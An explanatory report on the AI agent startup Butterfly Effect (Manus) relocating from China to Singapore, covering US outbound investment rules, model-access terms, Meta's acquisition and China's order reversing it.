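# Butterfly Effect and the debate over Chinese-founded AI startups moving abroad

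## Why Chinese AI founders moved abroad, and what Butterfly Effect did

Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, such as researching a market or writing a program. Chinese entrepreneurs founded the company in Beijing in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for more than $2 billion according to press reports. China banned the sale in April 2026, and the company has since become independent again.

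Founders, investors and officials in both countries have used these events to argue over whether an AI company that began in China can stop being Chinese by moving. In *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, Gordon (2026) asked whether Manus was a Chinese company, a Singaporean one or both. The question is hard to answer because Butterfly Effect's place of registration, headquarters, shareholders, engineers and founders' citizenship did not all change country together.

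Some of the confusion comes from a corporate structure that is older than the AI boom. A Chinese startup that wants foreign money often sets up an offshore holding company, typically in the Cayman Islands, which takes the investment and owns or controls the Chinese business. The startup can then be foreign on paper while everyone in it works in Beijing or Shenzhen. "Singapore-washing" is a critical term for also moving the headquarters or registration to Singapore so that outsiders stop treating the company as Chinese. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) lists global capital, fast visas and a welcoming regulator as benefits for founders who move there. The term implies that the move is cosmetic, which needs to be checked case by case.

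### From a browser extension to Manus

Xiao Hong, Butterfly Effect's founder and chief executive, had already built and sold a business making tools for the messaging app WeChat. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was founded in April 2022. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Its first product, Monica, was a browser extension that summarised videos and documents. In 2023, Monica gave users access to all the major language models through one interface.

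Butterfly Effect chose not to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other products run. In interviews translated in ChinaTalk's *Manus*, Xiao said he would not consider working on big models without a much larger business, and recalled telling investors that "if you can perfect the shell, that's still a big deal". The choice made the company unusually easy to move, since most of what it had was code and a team. It also made the company dependent on American suppliers. Manus ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude, as a co-founder confirmed soon after the launch. Claude is not available in China, and ChinaTalk noted that offering a product built on it there would have been illegal. Butterfly Effect therefore had its engineers in China but could sell its product only outside the country, chiefly in North America, Japan and South Korea.

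Part of Butterfly Effect's corporate structure was abroad well before anyone moved. The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal That Goes to the Heart* (2026) traced a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, to 2023 and reported that it was wholly owned by a Cayman Islands parent, Butterfly Effect Holding. The Wire China took this as a sign that Xiao and the other founders were planning a move to Singapore as early as that year. That may be right, but a startup hoping for dollar investment would want an offshore parent whether or not it meant to leave. Manus's privacy policy, which has named the Singapore company as the product's owner since the launch, is somewhat better evidence of such a plan.

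Butterfly Effect raised its early money from the Chinese investors ZhenFund, Tencent and HongShan, which was called Sequoia Capital China until it split from its American parent. In early 2024 ByteDance offered $30 million for the company. Xiao refused, and by the end of that year a new funding round valued it at nearly $100 million. The company launched Manus by invitation only on 6 March 2025. It attracted so much interest that people listed invitation codes for resale at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $14,000), though ChinaTalk doubted that anyone paid that much.

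Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that had backed Uber and Snap early, then led a $75 million round at a valuation of about $500 million, and its partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the board. Press accounts date the round to April 2025, whereas Manus later wrote that it had raised the money "prior to our launch". Both may be right, since the product didn't open to the general public until May. Chambers cautions that the valuation is a press figure that the company never confirmed.

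### The move to Singapore, step by step

Soon after the round, The Information reported that the company's leaders were discussing a headquarters outside China. Founders and some investors were also considering a full split into two companies, one for the domestic business and one to run Manus in the rest of the world. Around the same time, the US Treasury began asking whether Benchmark's investment fell under American restrictions on funding Chinese AI.

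Manus's three co-founders moved first, relocating to Singapore in May 2025, The Information reported. In June the Singapore company changed its registered address from a secretarial firm to a WeWork office, and its filings listed a home address in the city for Xiao. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* reports that co-founder Zhang Tao told a conference there on 18 June that Singapore was now the headquarters. On the legal side, operational control passed over the same period from the Beijing company to Butterfly Effect Pte under the Cayman parent, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

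The staff cuts became public on 8 July. *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that more than 40 core technical employees had transferred and that the company was laying off much of its remaining workforce in China. Severance ranged from "N+3" to "2N", where N is one month's pay per year of service. Most later accounts say that about 40 of 120 people moved and some 80 lost their jobs, but the original wording could also mean that 120 remained in China after the 40 had left. The company gave little explanation, telling the Chinese outlet The Paper that it had adjusted some teams to improve efficiency, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025). Meanwhile, it was advertising for AI engineers in Singapore at 8,000 to 16,000 Singapore dollars a month.

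Butterfly Effect also deleted its Chinese social media accounts and blocked visitors with mainland internet addresses, according to Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026). Days after launching Manus in March, the company had announced a Chinese edition in partnership with Alibaba. It was to run on Alibaba's open Qwen models, which would have solved the problem of Claude being unavailable in China. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) noted in late July that nothing more had come of it, and the company shelved the plan. The Financial Times found that the company's offices in China were empty by August.

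Butterfly Effect left China more fully than most firms that critics accuse of Singapore-washing. In *Manus to Meta*, taocomms contrasts it with the fashion retailer Shein, which kept its supply chain and much of its expertise in China after moving its headquarters. The Internet Governance Project listed what a Chinese AI firm must do to pass as foreign in American eyes, from registering abroad and refusing state money to storing data outside China. Butterfly Effect had done most of the list, including the "extreme" step of shutting out Chinese users.

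Butterfly Effect had not cut all its ties to China. In January 2026 the Chinese version of Monica was still online, and Xiao was still the Beijing company's legal representative and second-largest shareholder. The founders remained Chinese citizens, and the Chinese investors kept their stakes through the move.

### The sale to Meta

Manus grew quickly in Singapore. On 17 December 2025 it announced annual recurring revenue of $100 million (current subscriptions projected over a full year). Including usage fees and other income, its annualized revenue was over $125 million and had been growing by more than 20% a month since the Manus 1.5 upgrade. The company then had 105 people in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. If only the founders and the 40 or so engineers had come from China, more than half of the staff were new.

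Twelve days later, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. It would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website. Neither company published a price. Smith (2025) put it at over $2 billion in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*, and other estimates range from $2 billion to $3 billion. Even $2 billion is four times the reported valuation of the Benchmark round eight months earlier and about 16 times the company's annualized revenue.

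Meta's conditions would end the ties to China that remained after the company's move. Its spokesperson promised "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" after the transaction, and an end to the company's services and operations in China. Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan would leave with their profits, while the roughly 100 employees joined Meta's AI organisation. The Wire China could not establish which entity had sold Manus to Meta, or whether the purchase included the Beijing company where the work had started. Meta would say only that it was winding down the Chinese version of Monica.

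### The founders' case for leaving

Xiao's explanation was mostly about customers. On a 2025 podcast quoted by The Wire China, he said that people abroad were perhaps five times as willing as Chinese users to pay for software, and that they could pay in dollars. He had held a similar view for years, and had aimed Monica at consumers overseas because he thought that market was larger and more commercially viable. The fivefold figure is his estimate and isn't based on a survey. Still, Butterfly Effect had about 100 people and $100 million in subscriptions, none of it from Manus users in China, which is decent evidence that the foreign market existed.

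Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, argues in Analyse Asia's *The Real Reason Chinese AI Startups Are Going Global with Jing Yang* that consumer software startups such as Butterfly Effect can no longer serve both China and foreign markets. An agent generates text and images, so in China it must meet censorship and data rules that don't apply to a foreign product. Founders therefore have to decide on the first day whether to build for China or for other markets. ByteDance serves both only by running separate apps, which would be hard for a startup.

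China could fund a young agent company, but it was much less able to supply the later rounds and a lucrative exit. Yang reported that HongShan had invested only about a quarter of the $9 billion or so that it raised in 2022, though almost half of its fund for the youngest companies was already spent. Very large late-stage deals had nearly vanished because investors were finding it hard to sell their stakes, partly because Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 made overseas listings much harder. Butterfly Effect had raised Chinese money without trouble and was turning more away. The Wire China reports that it declined approaches from Chinese authorities, and Xiao publicly denied a rumour that the Wuhan city government would invest. Government money would have made later rounds and an exit harder to get in America. Lin writes in *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* that a Chinese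 headquarters already causes an American venture firm trouble with foreign ownership rules and with its own backers.

Access to American models is the argument for moving abroad that fits Manus best. Shen Meng, an analyst at Xiang Song Capital, told zhangxinyue that agent companies are more exposed than model developers because they depend on many outside models, and a Chinese headquarters limits their dealings with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A company like DeepSeek, which trains its own models, can survive losing access to Claude. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said that if Manus had stayed Chinese, "its core product would have disappeared".

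Access to chips is a weaker reason for Butterfly Effect's move, though press reports stressed it heavily. The company trained no foundation model, and the heaviest computing behind Manus ran on its model suppliers' machines. Still, a source close to the company told zhangxinyue that its work had slowed because it couldn't get Nvidia's most advanced processors, and Lin calls chip access "a major factor". The company may have wanted chips for smaller models or for later plans. The argument is far stronger for companies that train their own systems.

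Finally, many founders want to shed the label "Chinese", according to Yang, who calls the word somewhat toxic in Western business. Lin writes that being known as a "Chinese AI company" complicates partnerships in America and Europe, and that TikTok's troubles show it is easier to relocate early than to take a grown company apart under pressure. Xiao seems to have accepted all this as a fact of life. He told an interviewer around the time of the launch that he could treat geopolitics only as an input.

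### HeyGen, the earlier case

Founders wondering whether leaving China could work had an example in HeyGen, which Benchmark had also funded. Its software generates videos of talking avatars and translates speech with matching lip movements. Its founders, Joshua Xu and Wayne Liang, studied in Shanghai and at Carnegie Mellon University and then worked for American app companies. According to Kumakura's company profile, *HeyGen*, the company was founded in Shenzhen in December 2020 under the name Surreal. Its first investors were Chinese: HongShan (then Sequoia China) and ZhenFund in March 2021, and IDG Capital that August.

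In 2022 the founders moved the company to Los Angeles and renamed it Movio. They wanted advanced chips to train their systems and American corporations as customers. The chips mattered more to HeyGen than to Manus because HeyGen had its own video model. The company took the name HeyGen in April 2023. Xu and Liang then cut its ties to China one at a time.

After American lawmakers raised concerns about the company's links to China, HeyGen first asked its Chinese shareholders, including IDG Capital, Baidu Ventures, HongShan and ZhenFund, to sell to American investors. In November 2023 the American firm Conviction Partners led a $5.6 million investment at a valuation of $75 million, and Conviction's founder, Sarah Guo, took the board seat that HongShan's seed fund had held, according to Pandaily's *HeyGen Is Deregistering Its Domestic Entity*.

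HeyGen then dissolved its Shenzhen company. Kumakura says the dissolution was complete in 2023, which is probably a little early. Pandaily, citing a Chinese business registry, reports that it began on 11 December 2023 and that creditors had 45 days to come forward, which runs into late January 2024.

Sources also give different dates and valuations for the Benchmark round, but their accounts are compatible. Kumakura puts it in March 2024 at a valuation of $500 million. The Information reported it while it was still open, as $60 million at $440 million, and Garfinkle (2024), in *Benchmark’s Victor Lazarte on what changes (and what doesn’t)*, described it as a new deal on 24 June. The $440 million was the value before the investment, and adding the $60 million gives $500 million. The Information also dated its report to four months after the previous valuation, or around March, so the terms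 date from the spring and the announcement from June.

The engineers were the last tie to China, and perhaps the most important. HeyGen had its headquarters in Los Angeles but still employed developers in China. The Information reported that the company began moving them to Canada, and that those who did not want to go resigned.

zhangxinyue presents HeyGen and Manus as parts of one response to American investment restrictions, which took effect in January 2025. For HeyGen the dates rule this out as the original motive, since it had left three years earlier for chips and customers. The order of events differs as well. HeyGen changed its address and began replacing its Chinese shareholders before it took Benchmark's money, over about two years. Butterfly Effect took the money first and then moved its founders, headquarters and core engineers within roughly three months, with its Chinese shareholders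 still on board. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that such a relocation is supposed to be a deliberate operating strategy and "not really intended to be a last minute step".

### Companies that moved and companies founded abroad

Wu Cunsong and Chen Binghui founded Tabcut in Hangzhou in 2022, but they found venture capital scarce and moved the company to Singapore in March 2024. Bloomberg's *China AI Startups Head to Singapore in Bid for Global Growth* (2024) attributes the move to investors, customers and the freedom to buy Nvidia's latest chips. Tabcut later raised $5.6 million.

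Press lists of startups that left China often include companies that were never headquartered there. For example, zhangxinyue includes MainFunc, which makes the agent Genspark. Former executives of the Chinese search company Baidu founded MainFunc, but they incorporated it in California. In July 2025 it had 24 employees in Singapore and Palo Alto and, according to one of them, no team or business in China. Asked whether such a company is Chinese, Yang answered "yes and no".

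Opus Clip, a startup in Sunnyvale, California, makes software that cuts long videos into short ones. Palazzolo reported in *AI Startups Raising Money From China Are Taking a Risk* that the company used engineers in China, who cost less, and had Chinese venture funds among its shareholders. When political pressure grew, it began moving those engineers to Canada and Singapore but kept its headquarters in Sunnyvale.

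Lovart, an agent for design work, is based in San Francisco. Its founder, Melvin Chen, helped make ByteDance's video editor CapCut a worldwide success. In mid-2025 he was preparing Lovart's full release with a team split between California and China and money from a Chinese venture fund. Despite its American base, Lovart had much the same mix of people and capital that Butterfly Effect was then trying to leave behind.

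## Whether moving takes a company outside American rules on capital and models

Before Butterfly Effect moved to Singapore, Benchmark led its $75 million round in the spring of 2025, and critics in the United States objected that an American fund was paying for Chinese AI. The move could help the company with the US Treasury's outbound investment rules, which limit what Americans may fund, and with the terms on which American AI companies sell access to their models.

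### The case against the Benchmark investment

Other venture capitalists were among the first to object. Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of Lux Capital, wrote on X that the investment "makes zero sense", according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund wrote that he was not calling Benchmark's partners Chinese assets, but that they were "def assets to China". That May, Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican who had sponsored bills to restrict such investments, asked on X who thought it was a good idea for American investors to subsidise the country's biggest adversary in AI. The deal also came up at a Senate hearing on 8 May, where Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that it was a good question whether such investments helped America. He said the country should bring talented people over and let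 the money follow them.

The critics' case applies even to a small investment. According to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the 2023 executive order behind the investment rules was partly about the "intangible benefits" that come with American money and help companies succeed. Benchmark brought Butterfly Effect its famous name and a partner on the board. Speaking later to Wiseman and Tang for *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued more generally that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can".

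Critics could also point to the team's skills. Ji Yichao, Manus's chief scientist, had published open models in 2024 that aimed to reproduce o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model. In April 2025 he wrote that the Manus agent had shown "emergent capabilities". If he was right, a team in China was advancing AI with American money, even without a large model of its own, and its members would keep the same skills if the company moved.

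This is a reasonable worry, but none of these critics cited a military use of Manus. Semafor's Reed Albergotti doubted that $75 million could do much in AI research. He still wanted the government to vet the deal, and thought Benchmark's decision not to notify the Treasury pointed to a fault in the process.

Benchmark declined to comment, but people familiar with its lawyers' advice said several American law firms had told it that the rules did not cover the investment. By far the stronger of the lawyers' two arguments was that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models. They also concluded that Butterfly Effect was not technically based in China, because its parent was a Cayman Islands company and its employees worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. One person added that Manus kept all its data outside China on cloud servers run by Western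 companies.

### What the Treasury rule covers

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), 31 CFR Part 850, took effect on 2 January 2025. It restricts investments by American investors who know, or should have found out, that a company meets the rule's definition of Chinese and does certain kinds of technical work.

A company is Chinese in this sense if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or if its principal place of business, the main location from which managers direct it, is there. It is also Chinese if Chinese owners together hold at least half of its equity, its votes or the voting power of its board. These owners can be the Chinese state, Chinese companies or Chinese citizens who are not also American citizens or permanent residents. A Chinese founder who moves to Singapore therefore still counts as a Chinese owner. Where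 a company stores its data does not affect whether it counts as Chinese.

The rules also cover a parent company that is not itself Chinese if it has a stake in a Chinese company doing restricted work and more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or operating expenses is attributable to that company. Registering in the Cayman Islands therefore gives little protection to a business whose staff are mostly in Beijing.

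For AI, the rule sets limits by use and by training computation. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or that develops a system trained with more than 10^25 computational operations (10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences). If a system falls below those limits but was trained with more than 10^23 operations, they may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the investment. They must also notify the Treasury about investments in systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots. The rule does not restrict investment in other AI work unless the company is on one of several government blacklists and also does work that the rule covers.

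Manus is clearly an "AI system" under the rule, because the definition covers any software that runs even partly on a model. But the meaning of "develop" protects wrappers. Under the U.S. Treasury's notes to the rule, a company building on someone else's model develops an AI system only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying the model itself, and sending requests to Claude involves neither.

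Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, is harder to classify. The notes generally exempt fine-tuning done strictly for a company's internal, non-commercial use, which suggests that fine-tuning for a commercial product can count. Manus was a commercial product, and Semafor reported that the company fine-tuned some of the models it used, which included Alibaba's.

Suppose that Manus fine-tuned a model from Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's main open family in early 2025. Alibaba trained that family on up to 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For the version with 7 billion parameters, this gives

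6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 7.6 × 10^23 operations,

and for the version with 72 billion, about 7.8 × 10^24. Both figures are above the threshold for notice and below the threshold for a ban. If the Treasury counted Alibaba's original training and treated fine-tuning as a substantive modification, Benchmark should have filed a notice. If it counted only the computing that Manus added, Benchmark almost certainly owed nothing. Neither reading makes the investment illegal, so the most that the Treasury could probably have objected to was missing paperwork.

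### The test before and after the move

In April 2025 Butterfly Effect was Chinese under the rule, regardless of how its lawyers viewed its Cayman parent, because its founders still ran it from China. It very probably met the ownership test too. If the $500 million valuation included the new money, the $75 million investment bought 15% of the company, leaving 85% with the founders, employees and earlier backers, including the Chinese funds. Without a full list of shareholders this is an inference, but a Chinese share below half is very unlikely.

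An American fund considering a new investment in Butterfly Effect that autumn would have found its headquarters and founders in Singapore. Malay Mail noted in July that a Singaporean newspaper still described the company as based in China, but its offices there were empty by August. The move had not changed the founders' citizenship or removed the Chinese shareholders.

| Test in the 2024 rule | April 2025 | Autumn 2025 |
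|---|---|---|
| Parent incorporated in China | No, Cayman Islands | No, Cayman Islands |
| Headquarters in China | Yes | No |
| Managers direct the company from China | Yes | No |
| Chinese owners hold at least half | Very probably | Very probably |
| Develops a restricted AI system | Only if fine-tuning counts | Only if fine-tuning counts |

A company counts as Chinese if the answer in any of the first four rows is "yes", so the move alone probably didn't take Butterfly Effect outside the rule. The company was protected instead by its use of other companies' models, which it had also used in Beijing. To stop being Chinese under the Treasury's definition, it would also have needed new owners, which HeyGen had found before Benchmark invested. The move also couldn't affect the investment already made, because the rule depends on what the investor knew when it acquired the shares.

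### What became of the Treasury inquiry

The Treasury wrote to Benchmark to ask whether the investment fell under the new restrictions and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not replied when Semafor reported the inquiry on 9 May, and Malay Mail still described the inquiry as open in July. The Treasury has published no finding, and it did not penalise Benchmark in the first year after the inquiry. It issued the programme's first penalty in July 2026, a $200,000 fine on an unrelated company, Amidi, LLC, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

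The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that concern in Washington about the April investment had largely faded after the company moved to Singapore. The move could not change the investment's legal position, so the concern probably faded for political reasons. The company had cut most of its ties to China, and Meta's purchase was set to end the rest and give an American company control of the technology, so critics of the original investment had little left to object to.

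Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* gives a more legal explanation, which is that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the company moved its legal home to Singapore. However, the Semafor story that Rhodium links to appeared before the headquarters moved, and it describes doubt about whether a wrapper, a product built on existing AI models, advances AI at all.

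### The COINS Act and the proposed new rule

Until December 2025 the investment restrictions rested on an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. On 18 December, eleven days before Meta announced its purchase, Congress put them into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the debate, opponents of outbound controls argued that sanctions and export controls could already deal with the risks, while supporters thought new measures were needed against Chinese policies that push American technology towards Chinese competitors.

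The important change for a company that has relocated is the "direction or control" test in *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, which covers a company controlled by China, its government or a company based in China, even if it is registered and has its offices elsewhere. The law's ownership test is narrower than the Treasury's existing one, because it counts shares held by the Chinese state, political leaders and companies based in China but does not mention those held by ordinary citizens. On its own, the law might therefore be less likely to cover a company owned mainly by its Chinese founders.

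The Treasury's proposed rule of 22 October 2026 would remove most of that advantage. As Rhodium Group describes it, the rule would cover a company if a Chinese citizen or permanent resident could direct its management through votes, a contract or other means. A company's principal place of business would include wherever it does its main work, even if it lists its headquarters elsewhere. Rhodium thinks this is likely meant to prevent a "Manus 2.0". It would matter most for startups with headquarters in America or Singapore and their engineers in China.

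The proposal would also abolish the distinctions Benchmark's lawyers relied on. It would replace the thresholds for use and computing power with a ban on American investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The text calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Rhodium Group reads the proposal as covering agent software. The present definition of an AI system is already about as wide, so a wrapper would escape the ban only if the final rule kept something like the note on other companies' models.

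Under these terms, an American fund probably could not repeat Benchmark's investment, even with Butterfly Effect in Singapore, because Xiao, who runs the company, is a Chinese citizen and its product is an agent. Chinese investors have since bought the company back, which would probably bring it under the ownership test as well.

Moving would still help with one kind of deal, because the law exempts an American buyer that acquires Chinese owners' entire stake in a company located outside China. Meta's purchase fits that description. Under American investment law, a relocated founder may therefore find it easier to sell the whole company to an American buyer than to sell a tenth of it to an American fund.

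Comments on the proposed rule close on 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The existing rule applies in the meantime, and the new one would not be retroactive. The act excludes deals completed before 18 December 2025, so it does not cover Benchmark's original investment. Enforcement may matter as much as the rule's wording. The Treasury received only around 100 notifications in about 21 months, and it has been watching for deals that investors should have reported but did not.

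### Access to American models

Model suppliers don't have to follow the Treasury's definitions. They set their own terms of sale and can change them immediately, without public comment. At the time of the Benchmark round, these terms depended mainly on location. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each listed the countries where developers could use their models, and none of them listed mainland China. Moving therefore helped Manus a great deal, because having its founders, engineers and operating company in Singapore made it a customer in a permitted country.

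In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its models if their controlling owners are in places where it does not sell, such as China, no matter where the companies themselves operate. The ban expressly includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to improve rival ones. Under the ban, Chinese parent companies can no longer use the simplest arrangement, which was to buy access through a foreign subsidiary.

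Anthropic's 50% test is easier on founders than the Treasury's, because it counts shares held by companies but not those held by individuals. Suppose founders and employees with Chinese citizenship owned 45% of a Singapore startup, Chinese funds 40% and an American fund 15%. The Treasury would count 85% of the shares as Chinese and treat the startup as Chinese, while Anthropic would count only 40%, which is below its threshold. Manus may have been in roughly this position after its move, though its actual division of shares could have put it on either side of the threshold. Anthropic could also refuse a company below the threshold if it judged that Chinese owners controlled it.

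The buyback makes that position much harder to keep. If Chinese funds and companies now own more than half of Manus, Anthropic's terms exclude it despite its Singapore headquarters. If the founders personally hold enough to keep those investors below half, access depends on how Anthropic judges control. A supplier that restricts sales only by location could still sell to Manus. So could Alibaba, and Manus can also run Alibaba's open Qwen models on its own servers. Switching to Qwen would mean losing whatever advantage Claude had given the product.

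## China's objection to losing technology and talent

Chinese critics objected to Butterfly Effect taking technology and talent out of China, whereas American critics objected to money and help going into a Chinese company. In the Chinese critics' account, engineers in China built Manus with Chinese resources, and the founders then moved the team and its know-how to Singapore and sold both to an American rival.

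### The Chinese case against the sale

When Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Within months the company had dismissed most of its staff in China, shelved the edition planned with Alibaba and shut out Chinese visitors. The complaint that Manus abandoned its home market rests on these facts. It is a little unfair, because the company could not legally have offered its Claude-based product in China. But cutting ties to reassure Americans hurt the company in China, where regulators may treat the closing of a domestic service as evidence of a coordinated effort to extract technology, according to *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

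The best-known Chinese label for the sale is "洗澡式出海", literally "bathing-style going abroad", which means washing off a company's Chinese origins to escape regulation. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao attributes the label to Chinese state media in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) but does not name the outlet. A milder official line came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster. Its commentary on the ban, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*, called the decision unusual in its timing and force and linked it to international competition in AI. The commentary also relayed several reactions, including the view that selling the whole of Manus to foreigners carried significant risk.

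Zhang, who studies China's technology policy at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese state saw such a transfer as a "malicious loss of strategic technology". Zhang compared the company to a tree fed by local soil and water, which raises the question of whether China has a claim on the company when it is moved abroad and sold.

A Chinese disputes lawyer makes the economic argument most fully in the analysis published by Chambers. China offers startups plentiful data, inexpensive engineers, good infrastructure and cheap electricity. If founders use these to build a successful product and then sell it to a large American company, China loses its most promising AI companies just as they become valuable. The buyer may also want to remove a future competitor. Morgan Lewis adds that China would lose the benefit of its public spending on research and universities.

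China's objection is serious when it concerns engineers, because the country's main loss would have been the team and whatever it went on to build. The objection is weaker when it concerns subsidies. Butterfly Effect had turned down approaches from Chinese authorities, and cheap electricity matters little to a company that trained no foundation model. Its Chinese investors also stood to profit from the sale.

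### From the inquiry to the ban

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced an inquiry on 8 January 2026, ten days after Manus said it was joining Meta. Spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry would work with other agencies to assess whether the deal complied with rules on export control, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). Chambers also lists cross-border data transfers and acquisitions. *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says* (Liao, 2026) lists "foreign investment" where the others list outbound investment. The difference matters because outbound rules would cover anything the Beijing company had put into its Singapore affiliate, whereas China eventually banned the sale under its rules for foreigners investing in China. The review already covered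 national security, according to people familiar with it cited on 8 January in Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026).

In March, officials called Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, Manus's chief executive and chief scientist, to meetings in Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Quartz (2026). An opinion article in Asia Times dates the restriction to 25 March, after a meeting with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. Many accounts call this an exit ban, an official order not to leave, but Chambers notes that The Wall Street Journal described guidance to stay rather than a formal ban. Chambers also notes that China's Ministry of Commerce said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. The difference may have mattered little to the two men, who could not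 safely ignore such advice. The authorities have since lifted the restrictions.

On 27 April the NDRC's office for foreign investment security review prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) describes what was prohibited as "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project". The published decision was a single sentence that did not name Meta, and the NDRC gave no reasons. Every explanation of the ban, including those by Chinese lawyers, is therefore an inference.

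Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry" (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). The sale had already closed by then. It appears to be the first publicly disclosed deal that China both blocked and ordered undone under its 2021 review rules, according to MLex (*China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals*, 2026).

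### How the security review works

The Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment took effect in January 2021. The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the review system, and the office that runs it is in the NDRC. Foreign investors must file before they invest in two groups of sectors (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*).

Foreign investors in defence, sectors that support the military, and areas around military sites must file whether or not they gain control. In a second group of sectors, they must file only if they gain actual control. This group covers important farm products, energy and resources, major equipment, infrastructure, transport, cultural products, information technology and internet services, financial services, key technologies and "other important fields". Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) places Manus in this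 second group, under information technology and key technologies.

An investor has control if it holds more than 50% of the equity. An investor with a smaller stake also has control if its votes can materially influence shareholder or board decisions, or if it can otherwise materially influence business decisions, staffing, finances or technology. Meta was buying the whole company, so it would clearly have control. But a venture fund with 10% of the shares, a board seat and a say in hiring might also have control, and Morgan Lewis warns minority investors not to assume they are exempt.

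After a filing, the office has 15 working days to decide whether to open a review. A general review takes up to 30 working days. If concerns remain, a special review can take another 60, and the office can extend it in special circumstances. The office can then clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. Parties may consult the office beforehand and may change or withdraw the investment during the review. Chambers infers from these steps that the Manus ban probably followed failed talks. Roughly 70 working days passed between MOFCOM's announcement and the ban, enough to reach a special review, but the NDRC has not disclosed when its review began.

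If investors have already completed a prohibited deal, the office can make them dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Under the Foreign Investment Law, they cannot appeal the decision in court or through an administrative process.

Withers notes that the parties had not filed. Many foreign investors saw little reason to file, because the measures set no specific penalty for failing to do so, though Zhou mentions damage to a company's credit record, and the harshest remedy was to reverse the deal. At least before April 2026, a buyer who expected no review could reasonably risk not filing. But it was a mistake to treat reversal as no worse than a refusal in advance, because Meta had already begun to absorb Manus's staff and systems.

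The hardest legal question is how these rules apply when an American company buys a Singaporean one. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment made in China "directly or indirectly". Chambers' analysis suggests that the link to China is the work done by the Beijing company, of which Xiao still owned 28% in early 2025, but acknowledges that the decision does not identify the legal link. By calling Manus a "project", officials could treat the early research, the move and the sale as a single matter. Morgan Lewis writes that the Chinese company had been dissolved, which would have weakened the link, but Xiao was still its legal representative in January 2026.

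Meta's reply does not settle much, because China can ban a deal on national security grounds even if the buyer obeys every other rule. A better argument would have been that the sale was outside China's jurisdiction. But even a strong case for that would have been of limited use, since China could put pressure on the founders. Morgan Lewis says that China's power to enforce such an order against people and companies abroad depends on their remaining ties to China, including founders' families and the buyer's business there.

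### Why export control was a poor fit

China's technology export controls apply to what leaves the country, regardless of who owns the company. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. If Manus's technology required a licence, the company needed one when it moved the work to Singapore in mid-2025, not only when Meta bought it.

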